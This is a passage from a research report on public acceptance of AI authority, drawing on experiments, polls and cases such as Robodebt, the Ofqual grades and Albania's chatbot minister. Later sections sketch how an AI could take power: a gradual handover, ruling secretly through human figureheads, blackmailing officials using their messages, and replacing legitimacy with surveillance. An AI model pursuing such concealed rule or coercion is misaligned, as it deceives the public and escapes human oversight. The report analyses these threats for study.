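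Margalit and Raviv then offered two short tasks. One paid $3 and supposedly required a talent for seeing the bigger picture, and the other paid $1. A few days later, each worker learned which task they would get, and whether an algorithm or a named member of staff had made the decision. In fact the researchers had assigned everyone at random, and both tasks involved the same work.

Workers assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort. Several who missed out on the better-paid task complained that an algorithm could not know what they were capable of, but workers in the other group said much the same about the member of staff. Four to seven days after the task, an apparently different employer asked for their opinions again. Working for an algorithm had not changed their support for AI in public policy, whether it had given them the $3 task or turned them down for it.

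The task itself did change some opinions. Workers read eight short comments by experts and rated how positive they were. Some workers read about fashion. Others read about AI, with seven of the eight comments favourable for one group and seven unfavourable for another. Workers who read the mostly favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Those who read the mostly unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely to support it than the fashion group. Workers who were initially sceptical of AI also became more supportive after reading about its benefits.

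When Margalit and Raviv asked which favourable comment was most convincing, 26% of workers cited one about AI's accuracy and only 7% cited one about humans being emotional or tired. An argument for AI rule might therefore persuade more people if it relied on the AI's record rather than on the failings of politicians. But the comments had little effect on opinions about AI decisions that punish individuals, such as refusing parole. Workers had opposed AI most strongly for these decisions from the start, and a ruler could not avoid making them.

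In the experiment, contact with an algorithm changed no opinions about government, even when the algorithm had just made a decision in the worker's favour. Supporters of automation often hope that people will accept a system that works once they get used to it, and this result is evidence against the simplest version of that idea. However, the contact was only one message and a few minutes' work for a private company, and few people would expect that to teach them anything about parole. Stockholm drivers changed their minds about the congestion charge after months of driving under it. People ruled by an AI would also be judging the system they lived under, so familiarity might do more to make them accept it than it did for these workers.

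If people's opinions depend more on what they read about AI than on how an AI treats them, an AI ruler that influenced the news could gain support without governing any better. Under Bernard Williams's critical theory principle, support won in this way would not help to justify its power. But the comments changed opinions only modestly, and nobody measured whether the changes lasted beyond about a week.

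### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Many of these studies build on older research into whether people take advice from machines. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is at least as accurate. Their participants could earn money by relying on either a human's forecasts or an algorithm's. Participants who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

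In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues described the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people rely more on advice from an algorithm than on the same advice from a person. They asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then showed them advice. People changed their estimates more when they believed the advice came from an algorithm.

The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail. People might likewise trust an AI ruler a good deal at first and lose that trust after its first visible mistake. The Hamburg experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since participants penalised an incoherent decision by a human as heavily as one by the algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) adds that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in the relevant field. If so, an AI that took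 over a ministry might meet more resistance from the ministry's officials than from the public.

The meta-analysis *AI Aversion or Appreciation* (2025) covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It tests the idea that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for attention to the individual. MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales as an example of such a task. Raters scored the situation in each study on both points. The table shows the average preference for each combination, using figures from the paper's supplement that leave out eight extreme results. Preferences are measured in standard deviations, and a positive number means that people preferred AI. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

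| | Little need for individual attention | Strong need for individual attention |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The −0.43 is the most important figure for an AI ruler. Even where people see AI as more capable, they tend to prefer a human if the task seems to require treating someone as an individual. Setting interest rates might not seem to require this, but deciding whether a particular family can stay in the country would. An AI that got to know each applicant's circumstances might satisfy people even for the immigration decision. The meta-analysis includes no articles from after 2022, so its coders were judging much less capable systems.

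Attitudes may have softened since then. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades of research on consumers. On average they preferred humans by 0.21 standard deviations, but the difference was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, which suggests that short descriptions of imaginary decisions exaggerate people's objections to AI. These results may apply less well to government, because consumers can usually switch to another company, and responses were more negative in areas such as public safety, where government does much of the work.

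What people say may overstate their liking for AI as well as their dislike of it. According to *AI aversion or appreciation*, people's preference for AI is stronger when researchers ask about attitudes than when they observe behaviour. The two meta-analyses also disagree about whether people like AI more or less when it has a physical body.

### Keeping control

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) conclude in *Delegating in the Age of AI* that a wish to make one's own decisions may explain algorithm aversion better than distrust of AI does. They let the same participants delegate to an AI and to another human. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both outperformed them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

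This fits the poll in which half of respondents wanted AI to help them decide and few wanted anyone to decide for them. In government, however, citizens do not personally make a finance minister's decisions, so replacing the minister with an AI would take little direct control from them. Someone who cares only about making her own choices would have almost as much reason to object to the minister as to the AI. But she can help vote out the minister's party, and she would lose this small amount of control under an AI ruler.

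People sometimes want to give up control, particularly over decisions that might make them feel guilty. Irlenbusch describes two experiments by Hüholt and Szech in which participants faced moral choices that affected real donations, and handed them to an AI more often than to another person, apparently because it let them shift responsibility. Bigman and Gray's participants disapproved of machines making moral decisions, but they were not making the decisions themselves and had no responsibility to shift. A government might similarly let an AI decide which patients get an expensive drug. Voters might be relieved not to have the decision made in their name, but their relief would not show that they thought the AI had a right to make it.

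### Orders from a robot

People who would never choose a machine as their ruler might still obey its orders. In the 1960s the American psychologist Stanley Milgram tested obedience by having an experimenter tell participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which the participants did not know were fake. In his standard version, 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts, as FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* recounts. In other versions, obedience ranged from 0% to 92.5%, depending on factors such as how close the victim was and whether the experimenter was in the room.

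Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, repeated Milgram's procedure in Poland with a humanoid robot giving the orders to one group and a human to the other. Science in Poland explains that, for ethical reasons, researchers now stop at the tenth button, which supposedly delivers 150 volts. About 90% of participants in each group pressed all ten buttons. Science in Poland reports that two people in each group withdrew.

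With only around 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. It also stopped well short of Milgram's 450 volts, and people who will obey a robot up to a mild shock might refuse to go further. Still, the robot clearly did not cause mass disobedience.

In a later experiment, the same researchers and a colleague had either a robot or a human supervise people doing a tedious job. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) reports that people obeyed the robot to a significant degree, though less than they obeyed the human. A tedious job may be a better test than shocks for everyday government, because a ruler needs people to keep filing tax returns and renewing permits year after year.

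The participants may have obeyed the robot without accepting its authority as legitimate. They had also agreed to take part in university research, and may have assumed that the scientists had approved the robot's instructions and would step in if something went wrong. In that case, they were obeying the scientists. An AI ruler could gain authority in the same way if a trusted parliament or court had appointed it. The robot's success is weak evidence of how people would treat a machine without such an institution behind it.

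### Accepting a decision one voted against

Political scientists use the term losers' consent for the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept the result. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could increase it. The AI in their experiment helped people understand one another but did not rule, and the decision was presented as a majority vote.

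The 181 participants, all US residents, voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for hiring domestic workers over foreign ones. About half had already talked to an AI interviewer for around 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. A separately chosen group, also about half of the participants, explored a display that the researchers had built from such interviews. It charted interviewees by how strongly an AI predicted they would support the proposal. Participants could click on people to read about them and hear recordings of them describing their experiences, and listened to about six minutes on average.

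Everyone then learned that the vote had gone against them. Among people who had not been interviewed, those who saw the display trusted the decisions more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they better understood how the group had made them. They were also more willing to abide by the decisions (by 0.34 standard deviations), though this effect is less certain. The display did not change their opinions about the policies, so they seem to have accepted the result more while still disagreeing with it, as losers' consent requires.

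The interview made people feel heard, but it did not noticeably increase their trust. It also seems to have weakened the benefits of the display, which raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that they felt more invested in the process and so took defeat harder. If an AI ruler interviewed citizens before a major decision, those who lost might feel ignored, like the citizens in Esaiasson's research who doubted that politicians had paid attention to them.

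These votes changed no laws, so participants lost nothing by accepting the results. The display also showed both personal stories and how opinion was divided, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People who saw no display knew little beyond the result, and several called the process opaque. An ordinary breakdown of the votes might have helped them almost as much as the display would have.

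The votes were not genuine either. To make sure that everyone lost, Fulay and colleagues showed each participant real recordings from a selection of interviewees, most of whom seemed to be on the other side. One participant without the display correctly suspected that the process was rigged. Another, who had the display, wondered whether the percentages were real but was reassured by finding their own recorded voice among the profiles. An AI ruler that controlled such a display could win the same trust for a decision that most people had opposed.

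## Reactions to algorithms and AI systems already given authority

The participants in these experiments risked very little money, but governments have let algorithms help decide who gets a university place or a childcare payment. Some of those decisions led to street protests, court cases and the fall of a cabinet, but many others have attracted hardly any attention.

### Exam grades, childcare benefits and Robodebt

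In March 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, still had to produce A-level grades, which largely determine who gets into which university. It asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank their students in each subject.

For most classes, Ofqual's algorithm used the teachers' ranking of students but not their estimated grades. It took the school's grades in the subject from the previous three years, adjusted them for how well the current students had done in earlier exams, and assigned them in order of rank. If nobody at a school had recently got the top grade in chemistry, its best chemistry student was unlikely to get it, however good she was. In very small classes the algorithm used the teachers' estimates, which helped private schools because they have more such classes. About 39% of the final grades were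 lower than the teachers' estimates. Some students lost university places, and they could appeal only through their school.

The Dutch case concerned parents who received a childcare allowance. From 2013 the tax authority used a program that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the program treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications could not see the reasons for the score. If officials found a fault, such as a missing signature or a small unpaid fee, the authority often demanded the whole year's allowance back. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

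Australia's government used the Robodebt scheme to find people it had overpaid in benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had no work, so she would appear to have hidden income. Unless she could disprove this, often with payslips several years old, she would receive a debt notice. The government claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people in this way. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report, and heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after being pursued for debts.

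Resistance took days to succeed in England and years in the other two countries.

| System | When the harm began | How people resisted | What ended it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades | 13 August 2020 | Street protests and threats of legal action | The government let students have their teachers' grades | 4 days |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2014, in the first mass case | Appeals, complaints to the ombudsman, pressure from journalists and two members of parliament | A parliamentary inquiry, after which the cabinet resigned in January 2021 | More than 6 years |
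| Robodebt | July 2016 | An online campaign and two test cases | The government conceded in court that a debt was unlawful | More than 3 years |

The students had several advantages. They all got their results on the same morning, they could compare them with what their teachers had expected, and nobody suspected them of wrongdoing. Parents and benefit claimants each received a letter individually and might assume that they had made a mistake. Many Australians simply paid, and the government collected about A$750 million that it later had to refund. Most of those payments were probably acquiescence, but an observer in 2017 who measured acceptance by the number of people paying would have thought the scheme was doing well.

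Unaffected voters did little to end either benefits scheme. Australia re-elected its government in May 2019 while Robodebt was still running. The Dutch prime minister's party again won the most seats two months after the cabinet resigned. An AI ruler that wronged a minority might likewise stay popular with everyone else.

### The machine, the harm or the officials

Students in London chanted obscenities about the algorithm and asked instead for their teachers' grades, which were higher. The algorithm's grades were slightly generous nationally, with about 28% of entries in England getting an A or A*, up from 25% the year before. The teachers' grades raised this to 38%.

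An earlier dispute suggests that students and schools would also have objected in 2020 if people, rather than an algorithm, had lowered the grades. In 2012 English exam boards raised the mark needed for a good pass in GCSE English, an exam for 16-year-olds, partway through the year. No algorithm assigned the grades, yet pupils, schools and local councils took the boards and Ofqual to court. They lost, and no minister reversed the decision. The algorithm may still have made the 2020 protest larger and easier to explain.

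In the Netherlands, the algorithm played a smaller part in the scandal than many accounts imply. The first mass case began when a team of anti-fraud officials stopped the allowances of around 300 families who used the same childminding agency. Parliament had demanded a crackdown on fraud, officials chose to reclaim the full amount for small faults, and the country's highest administrative court approved this practice until 2019. The inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed all three. In Australia, government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging people's income in this way did not comply with the law. The royal commission held ministers and senior officials responsible.

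Politicians have more reason to blame the algorithm. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. It had done roughly what the education secretary had asked for by keeping grades in line with earlier years. This shift of blame is what the Chinese experiment on AI errors would predict, but it had limited success because many protesters also wanted the education secretary to resign.

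Harm to people who had done nothing wrong seems to explain most of the anger in all three cases. The cases are weak evidence that people would reject a competent AI, because it would not make errors like dividing annual income by 26. The exam algorithm is a more worrying precedent because it kept national results steady, as intended, and students still rejected it for judging them by other people's results. People could also reject an AI that was right about a population if they thought it had not considered them as individuals.

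### Line calls, strike zones and tax statements

Professional tennis has gradually handed line calls over to machines. From 2006, players at major tournaments could challenge a line judge's call and have a camera system called Hawk-Eye settle it. Camera systems later began to make the calls themselves. The men's tour adopted automated calls for all its events in 2025, and Wimbledon replaced its line judges the same year, after almost 150 years of using them.

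Players still complain, mainly when they have other evidence. On clay the ball leaves a mark. At the 2025 Madrid Open, Alexander Zverev photographed one that he thought contradicted the system, and the umpire gave him a warning. On grass and hard courts players rarely have a mark to photograph, so they may complain less there partly because they can't check the calls. At Wimbledon, an operator accidentally switched off the system on part of a court during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. A ball landed clearly out, no call came, and the umpire ordered the players to replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova was angry that the umpire, who could see where the ball had landed, had not made the call himself. The tournament kept the system but removed the operators' ability to switch it off during play.

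Major League Baseball chose a more limited arrangement. A human umpire still calls every pitch a ball or a strike, but since the 2026 season the batter, pitcher or catcher has been able to challenge a call, which is then decided by cameras. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. This reverses the usual hybrid arrangement, in which a machine makes a recommendation and a human makes the final decision.

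The league had also tried automated calls on every pitch in the minor leagues. Its commissioner, Rob Manfred, said players strongly preferred challenges and that this had influenced the choice. In the league's survey during a spring 2025 trial, 72% of fans said the system had improved their experience of the game, 10% said it had made it worse, and 69% wanted to keep it. The league favoured the change and surveyed ticket buyers, so true support may be lower. Players overturned about half of the calls they challenged in that trial, which regularly showed that the machine was useful.

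South Korea's professional baseball league has used cameras to call every pitch since 2024. The umpire hears each call through an earpiece and announces it. A few weeks into the first season, an umpire missed a strike call, and microphones picked up the crew agreeing to say that the system had called a ball. The league dismissed the crew chief and suspended two colleagues. The public was angry that the umpires had tried to blame the machine for a human mistake.

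In Denmark, a computer program calculates almost every adult's annual tax from figures that employers, banks and pension funds report, and no official looks at most of the resulting statements. Taxpayers can correct the figures, but many do nothing and the statement becomes final. So many people log on when the statements appear each March that the tax agency makes them wait in an online queue. Most of them are due a refund, which is surely part of the reason.

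Danes have been much less tolerant of automated property valuations. In September 2023 the government published provisional home values that would affect people's taxes. It valued some modest houses at several times what they could have sold for, and there was a public outcry. Opposition to machines in general can't explain why Danes accept one automated tax system and object to another. They could easily see that the valuations were wrong, and the valuations were also more likely to cost them money.

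All these systems apply rules that people wrote. Tennis had defined "out" long before anyone built a camera to detect it, and the Danish parliament sets the tax rates. Baseball's rulebook described a strike zone that depended on how a batter stood, so the league replaced it with fixed percentages of the batter's height, 27% for the bottom of the zone and 53.5% for the top, after trying other limits in the minor leagues. Players accepted the machine partly because they could argue with the people who set those numbers. They had also agreed beforehand on what a correct call was, and both teams faced the same system. With an AI ruler, people would often have no prior agreement on what a correct decision is.

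### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would join his cabinet. Diella had been answering questions on the government's public services website since January, and appeared on screen as a woman in traditional dress. Rama promised that bidding for government contracts would become "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

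Diella is a minister in name only. President Bajram Begaj left it off the list of cabinet members, and a decree made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, DW explains. CP24 (2025) reported that when journalists asked Begaj whether the appointment was constitutional, he avoided calling it a ministerial post. Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* reports that the opposition asked the Constitutional Court to consider who would answer for Diella's decisions. On paper, Rama would, so the decree gave new authority only to someone voters had already elected.

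It is also unclear which decisions, if any, Diella has made that someone could be held accountable for. A month after the appointment, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decision-making, and Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian technology specialist, called it "just a chatbot". By August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

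The protests took place mainly in parliament. On 18 September 2025 Rama played a video in which the avatar asked lawmakers to judge it by its function instead of its origin, an appeal to output legitimacy. Opposition members banged on their desks and walked out, and the speaker halted the debate after 25 minutes. They were also angry about the May election, whose result they disputed. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, thought that Rama had used the avatar to draw attention away from that dispute. Fortune (2025) reported that the opposition's main complaint about Diella itself was that the government would use it to hide corruption. Making the AI more capable would not answer this complaint, because the objection is to the people who control it.

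Critics soon had more reason for suspicion. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors moved against eight people over contracts at AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella. A court put the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. The prosecutors suspect that officials rigged tenders for chosen companies, and that the group's leaders used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their appeals, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). IntelliNews reported that by August 2026 the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Nobody had been indicted, and the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. The investigation was still active in October 2026, when the former director had to report to prosecutors twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t,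 Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*.

Officials gave conflicting dates for when AI would start working on tenders. Koha Jonë's *Ibrahimaj* (2026) reported on 7 October that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, expected it to start that autumn. But a government announcement, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gave her target as autumn of the following year. The later date looks more realistic, because Rama said during discussions of the next year's budget, when he presented the new procurement model, that the government was only then ready to start building the electronic system.

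The plans are also more modest than the original promise. Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* describes a system in which Diella would collect a company's documents from more than 40 public registers, so that businesses no longer have to. It would also help to write specifications, set price limits and check bids, but humans would still make the decisions. In the same speech, Rama said that contracts awarded without an open competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% the previous year. If his figures are right, ordinary reforms had greatly reduced one opportunity for corruption before Diella did anything.

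Albanians have therefore not had a chance to accept or reject an AI's authority. But the case suggests that it may be hard to use a machine as a neutral outsider if insiders supply it. Genoa got its *podestà* from another city, but Diella came from a government agency whose leaders are now suspects in a corruption case.

### AI candidates in elections

Voters in a few places have been able to choose a candidate who promised to obey an AI. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and said that VIC, a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology, would make all his decisions. OpenAI cut off his access during the campaign for breaking its rules on political use. Miller received 327 of about 11,000 votes in the August primary, or 3%.

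The businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" in the British general election that July. His AI would discuss policy with residents around the clock and turn their ideas into proposals, and he would vote in parliament as local people told him to. He came last with 179 votes, about 0.3%. This was a much weaker form of AI rule than Miller's and would have given residents more of a say than they usually have, but it was even less popular.

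An earlier candidate, Michihito Matsuda, did better, winning about 4,000 votes, or 9%, when he ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, in 2018. His posters showed a robot, and he promised that AI would make the city's policies fairer. In September 2025, a small Japanese party called the Path to Rebirth announced that an AI would lead it after its founder stepped down. The party had recently won no seats in two elections, and it still needed a human as its nominal leader.

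Unknown candidates with no party usually lose badly, so it is unclear from these results how many votes the AI lost them. Some voters may also have liked the idea but not trusted Miller to keep his promise, and others may have voted for him as a joke. The counts do show that the idea alone does not attract many people. Team Mirai, a Japanese party founded by the AI engineer Takahiro Anno, has had more success. Anno won a seat in the upper house in July 2025. The party uses AI to collect and sort the public's suggestions, but its politicians make the decisions. Its success fits the polls in which people preferred AI as an aid.

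### How one failure affects trust in other systems

When people turn against an algorithm after an error, their aversion is to the particular algorithm they saw fail. *Algorithmic Transference*, by Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung (2023), tested whether it spreads to other algorithms. In 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, people read about a mistake by either an algorithm or an official in a public service, such as paying benefits. They then judged how likely a different algorithm, or a different official, was to fail.

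People generalised more from the algorithm's mistake than from the official's. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that algorithms are much the same, whereas people differ. If a clerk in one town loses a file, few residents of the next town will doubt their own clerk. But if a program in the first town cuts off the wrong people's benefits, residents of the next town may well start to worry about their own town's program, even if another company made it and it works differently.

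An AI ruler could therefore lose support because of a scandal in another country. If one AI, rather than separate systems, ran the tax office, the courts and the hospitals, people would often be right to treat a mistake in one as a warning about the others. A human government can dismiss the official at fault and keep the rest, but people might not believe that an AI had been repaired, and they would have no easy way to check.

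The experiments recorded what people thought just after reading about a failure, so they can't show how long the effect lasts. Danes kept using their automated tax statements after the trouble with property valuations, which is some reason to think the effect fades or stays limited in practice. Years of correct statements may have mattered more to them than the failure of a different program, and a new AI ruler would start without such a record.

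### Scandals leave records and uneventful systems do not

A list of famous cases will make public revolt against algorithms look far more common than it is, because failures are documented far more than successes. Robodebt led to a royal commission, court judgments and hundreds of news stories because it went badly wrong, while almost nothing is written about a program that has paid the right pensions for 20 years. Rama had an obvious interest in defending Albanian procurement, but he made a similar and sound point when he said that one failed operation makes the news and 60,000 successful ones do not.

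Nobody knows how much more common the systems without scandals are, because few governments have published a full list of the algorithms they use. The Netherlands set up a public register after the benefits scandal. It now lists hundreds of systems, most of which have never been in the news. A researcher could get better evidence than any collection of scandals provides by drawing a random sample from such a register and asking the people affected by each system whether they knew about it, whether it had treated them correctly and whether they thought it had the right to decide.

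Without such a study, we shouldn't assume that people accept every system that has caused no controversy. People can't object to a program they have never heard of, and most Europeans in the 2024 IE University survey did not know that their government used AI in public services. Some of these systems may also be doing harm that nobody has noticed yet. For example, the Dutch algorithm that scored parents for fraud would probably have seemed uncontroversial in 2016.

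## What the evidence implies for an AI that actually ruled

In each of these cases, a government, a regulator or a sports league controlled the system and could switch it off. Writers on the risks of advanced AI worry about a system that nobody could switch off, and have mostly discussed how it might seize power, often suddenly and after a period of deception. Whether people would accept its rule also matters, because an AI that people saw as their rightful ruler would need less surveillance and force to stay in power.

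Acceptance could also help an AI gain power in the first place. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the worry that an AI that could not yet act in the world on its own might convince humans to act for it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens tolerably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that could replace these people with AI would have less reason to care what they thought of it.

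### What willing obedience saves a ruler

The political scientist Margaret Levi calls most taxpaying "quasi-voluntary compliance" because people choose to pay, but the state punishes those it catches not paying. She argues that people are more willing to pay if they trust the government to keep its side of the bargain and expect others to pay too. In *Legitimating beliefs*, Levi and Sacks (2007) use such attitudes, measured in surveys in African countries, as a sign that people consider their government legitimate.

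Rulers without legitimacy can still get obedience, but it takes more effort. Levi and colleagues point out that a government that relies mainly on coercion has to monitor people's behaviour, reward those who obey and punish those who don't.

An invented example shows how much a ruler might save. Suppose a shopkeeper would gain 10 by hiding some of her income, and would lose 50 if the tax office caught her. She may also feel a duty to pay. She pays if

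10 < (chance of detection × 50) + felt duty

If she feels no duty to pay, the chance of detection has to exceed 20%. If her sense of duty is worth 8 to her, the threat of punishment only has to make up the remaining 2, so a chance of just over 4% is enough and the ruler can collect the same tax with a fifth of the monitoring.

The savings depend on the price of monitoring. Suppose each percentage point of detection costs $5 per person per year with human inspectors and 1 cent with an AI that reads everyone's bank records.

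| | Cost per person without felt duty | Cost per person with felt duty | Saving across 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human inspectors | $100 | $20 | $800 million |
| AI monitoring | $0.20 | $0.04 | $1.6 million |

People's sense of duty is equally strong in both rows, but it is worth only 1/500 as much to the ruler in the second. A ruler that cared only about money might stop holding hearings and consultations once they cost more than they saved.

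Cheap monitoring could make such a ruler look lenient. If detection were certain, a fine of just over 10 would make the shopkeeper pay, even if she felt no duty to. A visitor might see small fines, full compliance and no police on the streets, and conclude that people were content.

Legitimacy would keep more of its value if the ruler demanded a great deal. If disobeying were worth 70 to someone, a penalty of 50 would not stop her even if detection were certain, and she would obey only if she also felt a duty worth more than 20. The ruler could raise the penalty, but some people will refuse to fight in a war or give up their religion whatever the punishment. Monitoring is also a poor way to get work that is hard to specify, such as kind nursing, though an AI ruler might need less of that work from humans. And an AI might want people's consent for its own sake, which this calculation leaves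 out.

### Legitimation, repression and co-optation

Taxpayers are only one of the groups that a ruler has to manage. In *The three pillars of stability*, Gerschewski (2013) argues that autocracies last by dealing with three threats. Ordinary citizens might revolt, so the regime tries to win their support (legitimation). Opponents might organise, so it makes organising dangerous (repression). Generals, business leaders and other powerful people might change sides, so it gives them reasons to stay loyal (co-optation).

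Gerschewski counts even "mere toleration" as a result of legitimation, so his first pillar includes some of what this report calls acquiescence. He thinks autocrats need legitimation because repression alone is too expensive to keep a regime stable for long. But the regimes he wrote about had to pay and feed their secret police. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance much more extensive and accurate, and to let governments predict unrest and shut it down early.

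AI could also reduce the need for co-optation. An AI that controlled its own weapons would not have to keep an army happy, as a human dictator does. Until it did, it would depend on the people who ran its data centres, supplied its electricity and commanded its troops, and any of them might demand a share of power.

Gerschewski's framework is a better guide to what a ruler has to manage than to how long the ruler will last. Researchers who tested it on autocracies with competitive elections found that it explained only a limited amount about which ones survived. It also doesn't explain how an AI would first win support, which would depend on how the AI came to power.

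### Ruling openly on results

Some of the evidence suggests that people might accept an AI that ruled openly and asked to be judged by its record. In the British experiment on visas and parking permits, greater accuracy could make up for the loss of appeals. In the surgery study, most participants chose the computer once they knew it succeeded more often than the doctor. China's government seems to have majority support without national elections, even after researchers allow for people hiding their views.

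Most of the evidence about rulers, as opposed to permits and operations, suggests that people would be reluctant to accept an AI. About two-thirds of the Collective Intelligence Project's respondents would never let an AI make the rules, even if it were more accurate. German participants thought the same EU budget would achieve less if an AI had chosen it. Levi (2019) distinguishes the reliable provision of goods and services from the legitimacy of those in power, and argues that trustworthiness may be necessary for legitimacy but is not sufficient.

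Support based on results also has to be earned repeatedly. Gerschewski gives the example of East Germany, which came under pressure in the 1970s to rely less on utopian promises and more on performance, then failed to perform. In Mexico, economic growth won votes for the Institutional Revolutionary Party for decades, but younger voters who had never known that growth voted the party out in 2000. A competent AI might avoid such failures, but it could still struggle to keep young people's support. Those born under its rule would not remember the government it replaced, so they might take its results for granted.

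An AI that ruled openly would therefore probably start with most people against it. It could win some of them over where its results were easy to see and nearly everyone wanted them, as Stockholm's congestion charge did. Being installed by a lawful vote would also help, but the polls suggest it would lose that vote.

### Handing over decisions one at a time

AI might come to rule without people ever voting on it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which governments hand over more and more of their work to AI because each step makes sense at the time. AI is cheaper than officials, can work at all hours and doesn't take bribes. A country that refused to use it could fall behind its rivals. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean.

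This could happen without a plot, and possibly without a single AI ruler, since many separate systems could end up making the decisions. Citizens might see less crime and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil money and can neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies' profits might also neglect its citizens, even if elections continued.

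Much of the evidence suggests that people would go along with the early steps. They rate hybrid decisions about as highly as human ones on most measures, Danes accept automated tax statements, and many people would not notice the change.

They might resist once they noticed how far the handover had gone. The British participants in Wuttke's experiment lost trust in a state that could hardly return to human staff. More automation would also mean more chances for a scandal, and people who see one algorithm fail tend to become suspicious of others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A scandal as serious as Robodebt could interrupt the handover, if the state still had enough trained people to take the work back.

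It is also unclear whose authority people would be accepting. If the housing applicant follows a rule because she thinks parliament made it, she accepts parliament's authority, even if an AI wrote every word and no member of parliament understood it. If she found out, she might feel cheated, or she might not mind, since civil servants have always drafted laws that ministers barely read. No experiment has tested how people react to discovering that a government they thought was human has been following an AI for years.

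### Ruling behind human officeholders

An AI could also deliberately rule through people who pretended to be in charge. Ministers would announce its decisions as their own, and voters would keep choosing ministers. This differs from the gradual handover because somebody has to hide who has the final say.

The experiments suggest that this would work well as long as it stayed secret. Even minimal human review closed the gap in perceived fairness between robot and human judges, except among some Black liberals. A popular figurehead can also bring supporters, as Pétain did, although the study of the Vichy border does not establish that native officials reduce resistance to an outside ruler.

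An AI that secretly ruled through a human leader would lose much of its public support if people found out. Wuttke's participants also disliked a system with rubber-stamp officials and weak safeguards, and South Koreans were furious with the umpires who tried to cover up a missed call. The human leader might fare no better than the Shah of Iran, who was overthrown after ruling as a client of the United States.

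The officeholders would also be hard to control. Any of them could become a hero by revealing the truth, so the AI would need to bind them to itself. Gerschewski writes that the military government in Burma collected incriminating evidence against its own officers and gave each of them an area of operation profitable enough to keep them loyal but too small to make them powerful. An AI that could read officials' messages would easily find such evidence. However, a blackmailed official has a strong motive to help anyone who might overthrow the AI.

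An AI would probably meet the least resistance at first if it ruled through elected ministers. This would provide almost no evidence that the public accepts rule by AI, because they would be obeying people they had elected.

### How far an AI could talk people round

Polls and experiments measure what people think of AI now, and an AI ruler could try to change that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI changes minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

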